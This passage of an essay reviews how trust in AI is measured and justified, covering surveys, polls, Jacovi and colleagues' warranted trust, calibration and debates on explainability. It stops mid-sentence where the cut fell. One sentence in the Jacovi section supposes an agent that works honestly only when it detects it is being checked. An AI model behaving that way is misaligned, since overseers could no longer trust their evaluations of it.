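Psychologists usually measure trust by having people rate a list of statements. The widely used Trust in Automation Scale has 12, including "I am confident in the system", "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". The first expresses an attitude, the second a judgement of performance and the third a moral judgement, but the scale combines them into a single score. Someone who thinks the system is competent but dishonest can therefore get the same middling score as someone who thinks it is honest but incompetent.

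Everett and colleagues do not see this as simply an error. They think that expecting a system to perform well is often part of trusting it, and that separating the two may be neither possible nor desirable. That seems right for many purposes, but anyone who wants to address low trust needs to know what people doubt, because a more accurate system will not reassure someone who thinks it serves the wrong people.

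Lai and colleagues developed a newer scale with 934 people in China, and it has a different problem. Its ten statements fall into three groups. One concerns capability ("Generative AI tools have powerful capabilities") and another concerns care ("Generative AI tools can show care and warmth toward me"). The third concerns transparency, and its statements are conditional, for example "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". Someone who deeply distrusts chatbots could agree strongly with that, which would raise their trust score, while someone who already trusts chatbots completely might disagree because they could not trust them more than they do. Lai and colleagues mean this group to capture how far people base their trust on transparency, which is worth knowing, but they also average it with the other two into an overall trust score. In their data, once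 they took the other two groups into account, people who scored higher on transparency used AI less often.

Trust is even harder to compare between countries. One review that scored average trust in AI from 0 to 100 found scores from about 47 in Spain to about 80 in Malaysia. Some of that gap may come from who took part or how people use rating scales. Translation can matter too. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) reports that the Yoruba word translators use for trust, *gbekele*, means dependability, while the Tswana word *tshepa* means the expectation that others will behave responsibly. Yoruba and Tswana speakers who are asked whether they trust AI may therefore be answering different questions.

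Another drawback of asking about "AI" in general is that respondents must decide what to picture. In a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff.

Even a perfect questionnaire would measure only whether users believe the system is reliable, not whether it is. If 80% of users agree that "The system is reliable", they may still be wrong.

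### Distrust and use

Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, however pollsters ask. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, all with randomly recruited samples, and found more negative than positive views in every one. The wording affected the results. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a third option, "equally". In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. Strong feelings were mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey in October 2026, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. A separate set of Ipsos charts, *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, shows that most Americans think AI's effect on society today is mixed, while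 35% call it negative and 10% positive.

In a late September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

None of these questions is about trust in a particular system. A translator might fear what AI will do to her job because she thinks a translation program is superb. Quinnipiac University comes closer by asking how much of the time people can trust AI-generated information. Its report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes trust as still low in March, while use was rising. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, and 35% at least a fair amount.

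Meanwhile, use of AI has grown quickly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily at work rose from 15% to 23%. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of chatbots had nearly doubled, from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) put daily users at about one in four. These results probably differ because the surveys asked different questions, but both show growth. Concern did not fall as use spread. In Pew's yearly figures, the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

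Separate figures for AI use and distrust across the whole population don't show that people use AI although they distrust it, because the users and the distrusters could be different people. YouGov's poll allows a rough check, since it covered both. It found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% distrusted it. These add up to 121%, so at least 21% must have done both. But only 23% used AI regularly, and all of them could be among the 35% who trusted it. The figures are also less reliable than those in Roser's comparison, because YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, and Roser left out polls of that kind as prone to bias.

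International comparisons have the same limitation, because a country can have many users and many worriers without anyone being both. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that rich countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

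Lai and colleagues mention that people may use AI without trusting it because it is convenient, their employer requires it, switching is difficult or they have no alternative. People also rely on AI less when the stakes are higher. One participant interviewed at a Chinese high school used AI drafts unchanged for unimportant work but checked specialised answers against academic sources. Labow reports that 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue in the November 2026 elections, but only 10% to decide how to vote. These figures fit the pattern but do not prove it. Someone who checks everything a chatbot tells them accepts little vulnerability, so their use is hardly trusting behaviour. High use alone therefore does not show that people trust AI.

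The moral advice studies are stronger evidence of a gap between attitude and behaviour, because they measured both in the same experiment. In a cross-cultural study by Claessens and colleagues, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their moral judgements about as much after advice from either. People can accept a good argument without trusting its source, but Landes, Francis and Everett found that AI moral advice persuaded people even when it came without good reasons, as though they had judged it good enough. If so, people who say they distrust AI may be less protected from bad advice than they think.

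### Persuading people to trust and helping them decide

Natasha Dwyer, who studies trust in digital environments, distinguishes two responses to low trust. *Trust enforcement* means persuading people to trust the system, while *trust empowerment* means giving them what they need to decide for themselves. Enforcement can be mild, as when a bank gives its loan chatbot a friendly face and a "trustworthy AI" badge so that customers will stop hesitating. The bank practises empowerment when it tells customers how often the chatbot gets loan questions wrong, lets them check its sources, and offers a human adviser to those who prefer one.

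Whether a measure helps users judge a system or only makes it seem trustworthy depends on more than the measure's form. A list of sources helps a user decide whether to trust an answer if the sources support it, but if they have little to do with the answer, the list only makes it look well founded. A practical test is to ask what effect the measure would have if the system were bad. Published error rates would put people off a bad system, whereas a friendly face would make it just as appealing as a good one.

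Kara complains that public discussion has moved from whether people should trust a system to how to make them want to. Persuasion can also be used to reduce trust. Amugongo and colleagues mention a proposal by researchers in Mozambique that AI systems should "dampen" the trust of vulnerable groups. This might well protect people from harm, but a designer who does it by making a good system look untrustworthy has also decided for them whether to trust it.

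Empowerment has limits, because reading error rates takes time and some knowledge of statistics, and people are more inclined to trust AI when a demanding task leaves them little attention for anything else. Information also does little for people who have no way to refuse AI. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to medical care. They may have found it useful, or they may have fewer alternatives to compare it with. For some of them, access to a doctor would probably help more than better information about the chatbot's accuracy.

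### Why more trust is a poor goal

A campaign to raise trust in AI generally will raise it in bad systems as well as good ones. Governments and companies often treat low public trust as a problem to solve, and sometimes it is, but raising trust in this way can make decisions worse. Suppose that people working alone get 80 of every 100 cases right, that one app gets 95 right, and that another gets 60. If a campaign persuades the users of each app to follow it instead of their own judgement, users of the better app gain 15 correct answers per hundred and users of the worse one lose 20. If the apps are equally popular, trust rises but decisions get worse on average. Telling people which app was more accurate than they were would have produced only half as much new trust, but users of the better app would still have gained their 15 correct answers and users of the worse one would have lost none.

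Everett and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted AI too much when making risky financial decisions, identifying food, and judging whether a person was an enemy combatant or a civilian.

A ministry or company that measures its success by how many people say they trust AI can also easily raise that number through advertising, without improving any system, and this may be cheaper than lowering the error rate. Baltes and colleagues warn that trust without a clear definition becomes an empty marketing concept, because nobody can check a claim to have increased it. Companies can misuse certification labels in the same way, as some have misused environmental labels. Metzinger similarly called the European guidelines "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". That is harsh, since the guidelines set demanding requirements, but it does describe such requirements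 if nobody enforces them.

A better aim, and DARPA's official one, is for people to trust each system about as much as it deserves. Average trust might rise or fall as a result, depending on how good the systems are. People would still have to decide whether to use them. Everett and colleagues imagine an AI system that marks students' work as well as teachers do. Parents could be right to trust its marks and still prefer that a teacher read their children's essays.

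## When trust in an AI system is warranted

A person's trust can match a system's quality by luck. A patient might trust an excellent skin-cancer app because she likes its design. She correctly expects good results, but she would expect them just as confidently from a useless app with the same design. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call such trust *unwarranted*. On their account, which much later research uses, trust is warranted only if it comes from the system's ability to do what the user trusts it to do.

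### Contracts and risk

People trust a system to do something in particular, which Jacovi and colleagues call the *contract*. A contract may be a law, an explicit promise or only a shared expectation, and it applies in a particular context. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom they quote, trusts his word processor with simple documents but is confident that it will crash on a long one. Accuracy is one possible contract, and the European guidelines suggest others, such as protecting personal data or treating groups fairly. The idea comes partly from Hawley's account of commitments, but here the obligation is the developer's. The developer should state openly which contracts the system can fulfil, because users may otherwise assume one that the developer never meant to offer.

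The video recommender that posed a problem for Simion and Kelp's account is easier to describe in terms of contracts. It can be trustworthy with respect to the contract "keep people watching" and untrustworthy with respect to the contract "show people what is true". But naming the contracts does not settle which ones a system ought to keep.

Trust also requires the user to be aware of a risk. A loan officer trusts a credit-scoring system only if she sees that a score could be wrong and that a wrong score would do harm. Many experiments do not meet this condition, because participants already know the answer or lose nothing if the system errs. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven sets of language tasks used to study explanations and judged that only two or three were both laborious enough for people to need help and serious enough for mistakes to matter. In one of these, the task is to determine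 what a clinical trial found about a treatment.

Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, a user who has never considered that a system might be wrong does not trust it, although that user may be in the most danger. This conflicts with Nguyen's account, in which a climber who no longer thinks about the rope clearly trusts it.

With contracts and risk in place, they define the main terms as follows:

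- A system is *trustworthy* to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person *trusts* the system to keep a contract if they believe that it is trustworthy to that contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does.
- This trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract could change the person's trust. Otherwise it is unwarranted.
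- A person *distrusts* the system if they believe that it cannot keep the contract and therefore refuse to be vulnerable to it. Distrust is warranted if the system's inability causes it.

Warranted distrust is desirable on this account. Few systems can meet every contract that matters, but people can still use an imperfect system safely if they distrust it on the contracts it fails to meet.

Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness by what an AI system is capable of, because they reason that it has no intentions of its own. That works for a classifier, but an agent that does its job honestly only when it detects that it is being checked, and cuts corners otherwise, is capable of keeping the contract and still breaks it. For such systems, "trustworthy" has to mean that the system would keep the contract in the conditions in which people use it, which is closer to the disposition that Simion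 and Kelp describe.

### The polished interface

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate unwarranted trust with a user who expects correct predictions from a system because it has a polished interface. Companies with large budgets can afford both good interfaces and good models, so the two tend to occur together and this user will often be right. But the interface does not make the predictions accurate. If the company put a worse model behind the same interface, the user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even if the system always performs well. Trust based on the quality of the predictions would eventually fall if the model got worse.

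In a 2018 study by Ghassemi and colleagues, which the paper cites, an interface could also increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

Sociologists often define justified trust by its outcome instead, as trust that the other person did not betray. Under that definition, a user who trusts a system because of its interface is justified as long as nothing goes wrong. Jacovi and colleagues understand why the definition is used for trust between people, since it is hard to say whether someone who meant to keep a promise but fell ill was untrustworthy. They think a stricter definition is possible for AI systems, whose capabilities are better defined.

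### Two sources of warranted trust

Trust is *intrinsic* if it comes from the system's reasoning. The user must understand how the system actually reached its output, and that process must match the user's existing idea of good reasoning. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree for a specialist medical problem, but gains no intrinsic trust from it without knowing which measurements ought to matter. The user does not have to understand everything, however. A patient may trust a doctor more for citing respectable studies that the patient could not read, and a user may be reassured to learn that a text classifier ignores the number of commas.

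Intrinsic trust is only as good as the user's standards and the explanation. A doctor might reject a system that has picked up a real but unfamiliar sign of disease, and accept one whose reasoning is conventional but wrong. If the explanation is unfaithful, the user is responding to something other than the system's reasoning. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* therefore proposes that developers of explanation tools publish contracts too, specifying when people can and cannot trust an explanation.

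*Extrinsic* trust comes from observed behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor who has made correct diagnoses for years. Users can watch a system at work, look at its results on test cases, or take the word of an expert who has examined it. In each case they are trusting the evaluation, so it has to be sound too. Ideally, only a system that could keep the contract would pass, but test cases never fully represent the cases a system handles in use. A test can be tailored to one contract. For example, equal error rates for two racial groups would support trust that a system does not discriminate between them, but would be no evidence that it protects their data.

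Explainability therefore has a more precise aim than raising trust. According to Jacovi and colleagues, explanations should make a system more trustworthy, increase trust in trustworthy systems, or increase distrust in untrustworthy ones. For example, an explanation can make a model that is no better than chance overall more trustworthy by showing on which cases it tends to be right.

### The three-step test

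Asking people whether they trust a system cannot show whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

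Suppose a system that advises radiologists is right in 90% of cases, until its developers secretly reduce its accuracy to 60%. Before the change, radiologists in groups A and B both accept 85% of its advice. Afterwards, group A accepts 83% and group B accepts 55%. Only group B's trust tracks the system's quality. Group A's seems to rest on something that did not change, such as the interface or the maker's name.

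The experimenters must keep everything else the same, and the radiologists must have some way to notice the change. If they never learn how their patients fared, even careful radiologists may trust the system as much as before. The test also improves on the definition by measuring how much people's trust changes. The definition requires only that changing the system *could* change their trust, and almost anyone would stop trusting a system that became bad enough.

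Tim Miller, one of the paper's four authors, later applied the idea to research on explanations in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022). He objects that most studies count an increase in trust as a success without establishing whether people should trust the model. He recommends that experimenters vary the model's quality, give participants something to lose, and let them choose whether to rely on it. In one design, participants get to know two systems, one of which the experimenters have secretly made worse, and then choose between them for each new task without seeing either system's answer. If an explanation method works, participants who receive its explanations will choose the better system more often than those who don't.

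*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) came close to the three-step test, but compared two groups instead of changing the system midway. The 373 participants judged whether ten written statements, on topics such as surgery and car accidents, were true, and saw the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector. About half learned that the detector was 89% accurate and the rest that it was 54% accurate, and the share of correct verdicts matched these figures. People followed the more accurate detector more, but with only ten statements each, they were probably responding to the stated figure and not to anything they had seen. If so, their trust was warranted only through the figure, and a false figure would presumably have produced the same trust. Participants were also less willing to follow the detector when it was more confident, especially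 when it judged that someone was lying.

People are worse at deciding when to trust advice if nobody tells them how good it is. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four doctors grade a language model's answers to 150 medical questions, and 44% of the answers were of low accuracy. Laypeople then rated a selection of these answers, mixed with answers written by doctors, and found the accurate AI answers more trustworthy than the doctors' answers and the inaccurate ones about as trustworthy. Their ratings may have reflected accuracy a little, but they were still strongly inclined to follow the inaccurate advice. Better models give fewer inaccurate answers, but that does not make the remaining ones easier for a layperson to spot.

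### Warrant and calibration

Suppose a third group of radiologists, group C, accepts 99% of the advice when the system is 90% accurate and 69% when it is 60% accurate. These numbers are invented too.

| Group | Acceptance at 90% accuracy | Acceptance at 60% accuracy | Change in acceptance | Acceptance minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 83% | −2 points | −5, then +23 points |
| B | 85% | 55% | −30 points | −5, then −5 points |
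| C | 99% | 69% | −30 points | +9, then +9 points |

Group C's acceptance falls by exactly as much as the system's accuracy, so group C passes the test as well as group B does. But the group trusts the system too much at both levels of accuracy.

Psychology has older terms for both properties. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *calibration* as how closely trust matches a system's capabilities, and *resolution* as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The three-step test measures something like resolution. Jacovi and colleagues note that other researchers sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", but group C's trust is warranted and poorly calibrated. Trust can also be calibrated without being warranted. Someone who accepts 90% of a system's advice because of its interface is perfectly calibrated while the system is 90% accurate, but still accepts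 90% when the system becomes less accurate.

Lee and See add a third property, *specificity*, which is how far trust distinguishes between a system's different functions, or changes with the system's performance over time. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for about 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned. The level of trust that suited the system on an ordinary day was far too high during the malfunction.

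Taken literally, the test would also reward overreaction. If accuracy fell from 90% to 88% and acceptance fell from 85% to 20%, trust would have dropped far more than the change in accuracy justified. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions a similar reaction in clinicians whose trust fell sharply after they saw a system make errors, even though its performance was still within the expected range.

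A doctor can accept an AI system's advice as often as the system is right and still make bad decisions. Out of 100 pieces of advice from a system that is 60% accurate, she might accept the 60 that are right, or all 40 that are wrong and only 20 that are right. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, she will do best by always following a system that is more accurate than she is and never following one that is less accurate, rather than trying to match her acceptance rate to its accuracy.

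Individual clinicians often cannot distinguish correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones. Trust may still be about right across the profession, because experienced clinicians tend to trust AI less than junior ones, who have more to gain from it, according to the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study made up mostly of nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations on average but still accepted half of them. By contrast, 223 dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues relied more on correct advice than on incorrect, but relied little on AI overall.

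Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a more basic objection to calibration as a goal. They argue that it makes sense only if someone knows the right answer, the standard for judging the system stays fixed, and the options and aims are settled in advance. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI tool which path to take. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is injured. The hiker's trust in the tool about distance was well calibrated, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about, and waiting or turning back might have been better than either path. Similarly, many medical decisions, such as a patient's choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one, have no correct answer against which to score the advice.

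The objection also applies to the three-step test, because experimenters cannot degrade a system by a known amount if nobody can say what a good answer is. But the idea of a contract can still be useful, because the patient can trust the system to give correct survival rates for each treatment and decide for herself what to do with them. Benk and Sokol themselves accept calibration for well-defined problems.

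### What the user knows and what is true

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) distinguish two senses of "justified trust" in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* In the evidence-based sense, trust is justified if it is reasonable given what the user knows. In the factual sense, it is justified if the system really is trustworthy. They think the factual sense is what ultimately matters, but they work with the evidence-based one because users have only their evidence to go on. The evidence need only make it reasonable to trust the system; it doesn't have to make it unreasonable to refuse.

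Having good reason to trust an AI system is different from the system being trustworthy, and either can occur without the other. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system after reading a convincing but fraudulent trial report trusts it reasonably but mistakenly. A patient who picks a good system at random is correct to trust it, despite having no reason to.

Warranted trust, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, requires more than evidence and a good system. A user might reason that polished interfaces cost money, that companies with money tend to build better models, and that this system is therefore probably good. If she is right about companies, she has some evidence for her trust, and if the system is good, her trust is also justified in the factual sense. It is still unwarranted, because she would keep trusting the system if its model were replaced. Indirect evidence can support a first guess,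 but the user cannot use it to detect when the system gets worse.

Philosophers have a related dispute about trust between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, internalists hold that people must have access to the reasons that make their trust rational, while externalists hold that it is enough if something reliable produced the trust, even if the person doesn't know about it. Jacovi and colleagues' definition is closer to externalism, because it depends on what causes the trust. For example, a patient might trust only approved medical devices out of habit, in a country where regulators quickly withdraw bad ones. Her trust would follow the devices' quality, though she could not explain why. Critics of externalism usually object that people who risk serious harm should be able to give their reasons. That seems a fair demand to make of a hospital choosing a system for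 thousands of patients, but it would be a heavy one for each patient.

### Misplaced trust and distrust

Miller's four-way table classifies trust as warranted if the system is trustworthy and unwarranted if it is not, and the reverse for distrust. Miller also writes that warrant depends on what caused the trust, but the table omits causes. It would therefore classify trust in a trustworthy system as warranted even if the user trusted it because of its interface.

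*Misplaced Trust and Distrust* (Starke and Ienca, 2022) also classifies cases by the person's reasons, which gives eight kinds of trust and distrust. The table adapts its examples of medical AI.

| | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a trustworthy system | A patient trusts it because of its record and proper trials. | A patient trusts it because it is convenient. |
| Trust in an untrustworthy system | A doctor trusts it because its advice for one patient agreed with medical guidelines. | A patient trusts it because of aggressive marketing. |
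| Distrust of a trustworthy system | A doctor distrusts it because it gave dangerous advice in one unusual case. | A patient distrusts it because of an antisemitic conspiracy theory about the company's head. |
| Distrust of an untrustworthy system | A patient from an ethnic minority distrusts it because its training data came only from other groups. | A patient distrusts it because of an unfounded belief that the company's head belongs to a secret cabal. |

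Trust or distrust is well placed in only two of the eight cases, when someone has a good reason to trust a trustworthy system or to distrust an untrustworthy one. The patient who trusts a trustworthy system because it is convenient comes to no harm this time, but Starke and Ienca point out that she is likely to trust untrustworthy systems for the same reason.

Some of Starke and Ienca's "good reasons" are weak. They acknowledge that agreement with the guidelines in a single case is thin evidence about a system, and a single mistake is thin evidence too. The hospital that relied on the fraudulent trial report would be a better example of reasonable trust in an untrustworthy system. The remedy for the hospital's mistake is better evidence, whereas the patient who believed the advertisements needs to start looking at evidence.

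*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how experts can come to trust bad advice for fairly good reasons. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust in the product, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% and 46% correctly. The radiologists had seen the system succeed ten times in a row and had no indication of which later suggestions were wrong. Errors were probably more frequent than in a real product, so the results do not show how often this happens in hospitals.

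## Whether warranted trust requires explainability

If a system's record can warrant trust without any view of its reasoning, then trust does not require explanations, though they may still be useful. Several philosophers argue that a record is not enough, because it shows only that a system gets results, and trust depends on more than results. The fact that people manage without explanations does not refute this argument, since people also trust things without warrant. But these philosophers have to show that no other evidence could take the place of an explanation, and showing that explanations help does not establish that.

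### Why good results might not be enough

In an example from von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, a client who is strongly committed to fighting climate change gives a broker money to invest. The broker knows this, puts the money into fossil fuels and earns a good return. The client may still feel betrayed, and with good reason. Von Eschenbach's argument runs roughly as follows:

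1. Trust is fitting only if a person has good reason to believe that the one they trust is competent and would act on their behalf.
2. Acting on someone's behalf means respecting their interests and values in how and why one acts, as well as getting the result.
3. Nobody can have good reason to believe that another will do this without some understanding of how and why the other acts.
4. People lack this understanding of opaque AI systems.
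5. Therefore trust in opaque AI systems is not fitting, however accurate they are.

One such system is Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers built to analyse 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases such as diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer better than people or simpler algorithms. Because the researchers do not know how it did this, they cannot tell a patient what is putting them at risk. On this argument, a doctor might rely on Deep Patient but should not trust it.

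Von Eschenbach asks for a fairly modest kind of understanding. A patient deciding whether to trust a surgeon needs to see that this particular recommendation is competent and in her interest. She does not need to study pathology, and a description of the surgeon's brain would not help. Likewise, users of an AI system need to understand the reasons for a particular output, which researchers call *local interpretability*, rather than the whole system.

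The third premise is the weakest. A list of the investments would reveal the broker's betrayal, even if the client did not understand the broker's mind. Much of *how* someone acts is visible from outside if one looks at more than the final result. Von Eschenbach's own example of a biased algorithm, COMPAS, supports this. Several US courts have used the program to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Journalists at ProPublica compared its predictions with what the offenders went on to do, and found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white ones. They did not need to know how the program worked to find this. Later analyses disputed their conclusion about racial bias, but raised other concerns that the program's secrecy made hard to resolve.

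Someone's motives are harder to discover from outside. Like Potter's employer, a broker who avoids coal only because it is losing money may act differently next year.

Ning Fan takes a stricter view in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan claims that opacity disqualifies AI systems as appropriate objects of trust. Taken by itself, this claim would seem to disqualify people too, since their brains are at least as opaque as any neural network. A defender therefore has to say what people have that makes up for their opacity. Von Eschenbach answers that people can give their reasons. Another answer is that people can take responsibility for what they do.

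### Who can vouch for an opaque instrument

The argument from responsibility comes from the philosophy of science. Scientists often lack the expertise to check their collaborators' work, so they have to trust them to be honest and careful. Peer review and good record-keeping reduce the need for this trust but do not remove it, because reviewers and record-keepers have to be honest too. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, accepts this widely held view and argues that opaque AI does not fit it.

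A biologist who doesn't know how an ordinary instrument such as her microscope works can trust the people who designed it, because they understand it and can answer for it. But the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *essentially epistemically opaque* if no human being could know everything relevant to how it reaches its results. Learning more removes ordinary opacity but not this kind. Koskinen argues that many AI systems are essentially opaque even to their developers. If so, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them, including for value judgements such as whether a classifier should err towards false alarms or towards missed cases. A scientist who depends on such a system would then have nobody to trust.

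Koskinen illustrates what can go wrong by citing a printed patch that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. To a person it looks like a small psychedelic jumble of colours, but placing it in almost any scene causes image classifiers to label the scene a toaster. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but she might miss a subtler error that was just as serious.

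Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen sets too high a standard for taking responsibility. Taking responsibility for a system could mean fully understanding its inner workings, or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably and by accepted procedures. Developers can have this kind of control without fully understanding the system. Parents are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old does, although they do not understand everything that goes on in the child's brain. Scientists do not fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required full understanding, they could not take responsibility even for their own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view gives companies an excuse, since they could say that nobody can answer for a system that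 nobody understands.

The example of the child is less persuasive than it looks. His parents may have to pay for a broken window, but that does not qualify them to vouch for his account of how it broke. Koskinen similarly argued in a 2024 response that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building a tool but unable to take informed responsibility for the knowledge it produces.

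The comparison with scientists' own minds is harder to answer. Koskinen replies that a scientific claim does not rest on how someone thought of it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but has to support it with data and arguments that others can check. When an opaque system classifies a huge set of images, there may be no such independent support. Koskinen accepts that opaque systems are harmless when they only suggest hypotheses that scientists then test by other means.

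In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist supports the diagnosis by pointing to plaques in a certain region and citing her training on thousands of scans and her record of accuracy. If that is enough support, an opaque system could offer much the same, because a post hoc method can highlight the part of the scan that mattered. Developers can check the highlighting by masking that part and seeing whether the system's performance drops.

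By this point, Peters is no longer defending trust without explanation, since one of Peters's conditions for trusting developers is that their systems' explanations be understandable and sufficiently faithful. Peters rejects only a requirement of *full* transparency, and von Eschenbach does not ask for that either. Peters adds that trust comes in degrees, so scientists could trust AI-based research somewhat less than other research without refusing to trust it at all.

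*Of opaque oracles* gives a more radical reply to Koskinen, using the example of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It argues that scientists can depend on such a system if experiments have established its reliability for the purpose at hand and if trustworthy researchers carried them out properly. Scientists then still have people to trust, because the testers answer for the tests, though not for the network's workings. This seems right for proteins, whose shapes laboratories can measure independently, but it works less well for value judgements, where there is no measurement to compare with the output.

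### Trust that needs only a record

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, agrees that some kinds of trust plausibly require explanation, but denies that people should have those kinds of trust in AI. Baron distinguishes seven notions of trust and classifies each as moderate or strong. The table shows how the argument applies to three of them.

| Notion of trust | What it adds to reliance | Needs an explanation? | Suits AI? |
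|---|---|---|---|
| Unquestioning attitude (moderate) | The user stops wondering whether to use the system | No | Yes |
| Discretionary authority (moderate) | The user lets the system decide something on their behalf and expects it to work as it should | No | Yes |
| Interpersonal trust (strong) | The user expects goodwill or moral commitment | Yes | No |

People have strong trust in a friend who looks after their cat if they expect her to do it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. They can reasonably expect this only if they have some idea of why she acts as she does. Baron thinks strong trust in AI is a mistake because current systems have no minds and so no goodwill. On this view, transparency would not make a system fit for strong trust, since it would reveal no goodwill.

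Discretionary authority is much like the discretion that Nickel says doctors give AI systems. Baron compares granting this authority to giving a lawyer power of attorney, and he compares the user's expectations to those of a driver whose car is under warranty.

Baron told Philosopher's Zone that moderate trust needs only evidence that the system works well. Suppose someone finds an alien device in a field, and it is excellent at suggesting recipes they like. Nobody on Earth can explain how it does this, even in principle. After enough good meals, it seems reasonable to depend on the device and to stop asking whether one should. Baron accepts that an explanation, or knowing that somebody has one, would make such trust easier. Robertson, replying to Fan, defends Baron's view that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems "given a sound inductive basis".

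The division into moderate and strong trust leaves out cases where someone has reason to ask what drives an agent's choices but doesn't expect goodwill from it. A user is in this position when an agent favours hotels that pay its maker a commission. Von Eschenbach's client likewise wants to know what the broker is aiming at, even if he doesn't care whether she likes him.

### Reliability as the basis of trust

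Baron's position is close to *reliabilism*, an externalist theory on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma apply a version called *computational reliabilism* to medical AI, which does not make the AI any less opaque. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), this theory holds that doctors are justified in accepting a chemotherapy dose that an AI system recommends if the system is reliable.

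Reliability here depends on formal methods, expert knowledge and established research practice as well as test scores. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality. This restriction is sensible, but it means that the theory does not rest on results alone. Someone has to know what kind of information the system uses and whether it is relevant to the question. In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma mention a common worry among commentators that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

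Alex London argues for putting accuracy first because if a hospital chooses an explainable system over a more accurate opaque one, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. London also points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. But the argument for putting accuracy first applies only where accuracy and explainability conflict. Peters cites evidence that simple, transparent models often do as well as complex ones, particularly on data whose features already mean something to people, such as income or age.

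Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the boldest claim, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas being able to run a model at will is both. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker, and gradually come to trust the device. People who bet on chess can pick strong players from their results even if they can't follow the players' thinking.

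Shen treats an AI system as a function that turns inputs into outputs and always gives the same output for the same input, if one counts any random numbers it uses as part of the input. To trust it, as on Jacovi and colleagues' account, is to expect it to keep a contract, but Shen's contracts state exactly which tasks the system will perform, on what kind of data, and what counts as success. How far it deserves trust is then a conditional probability:

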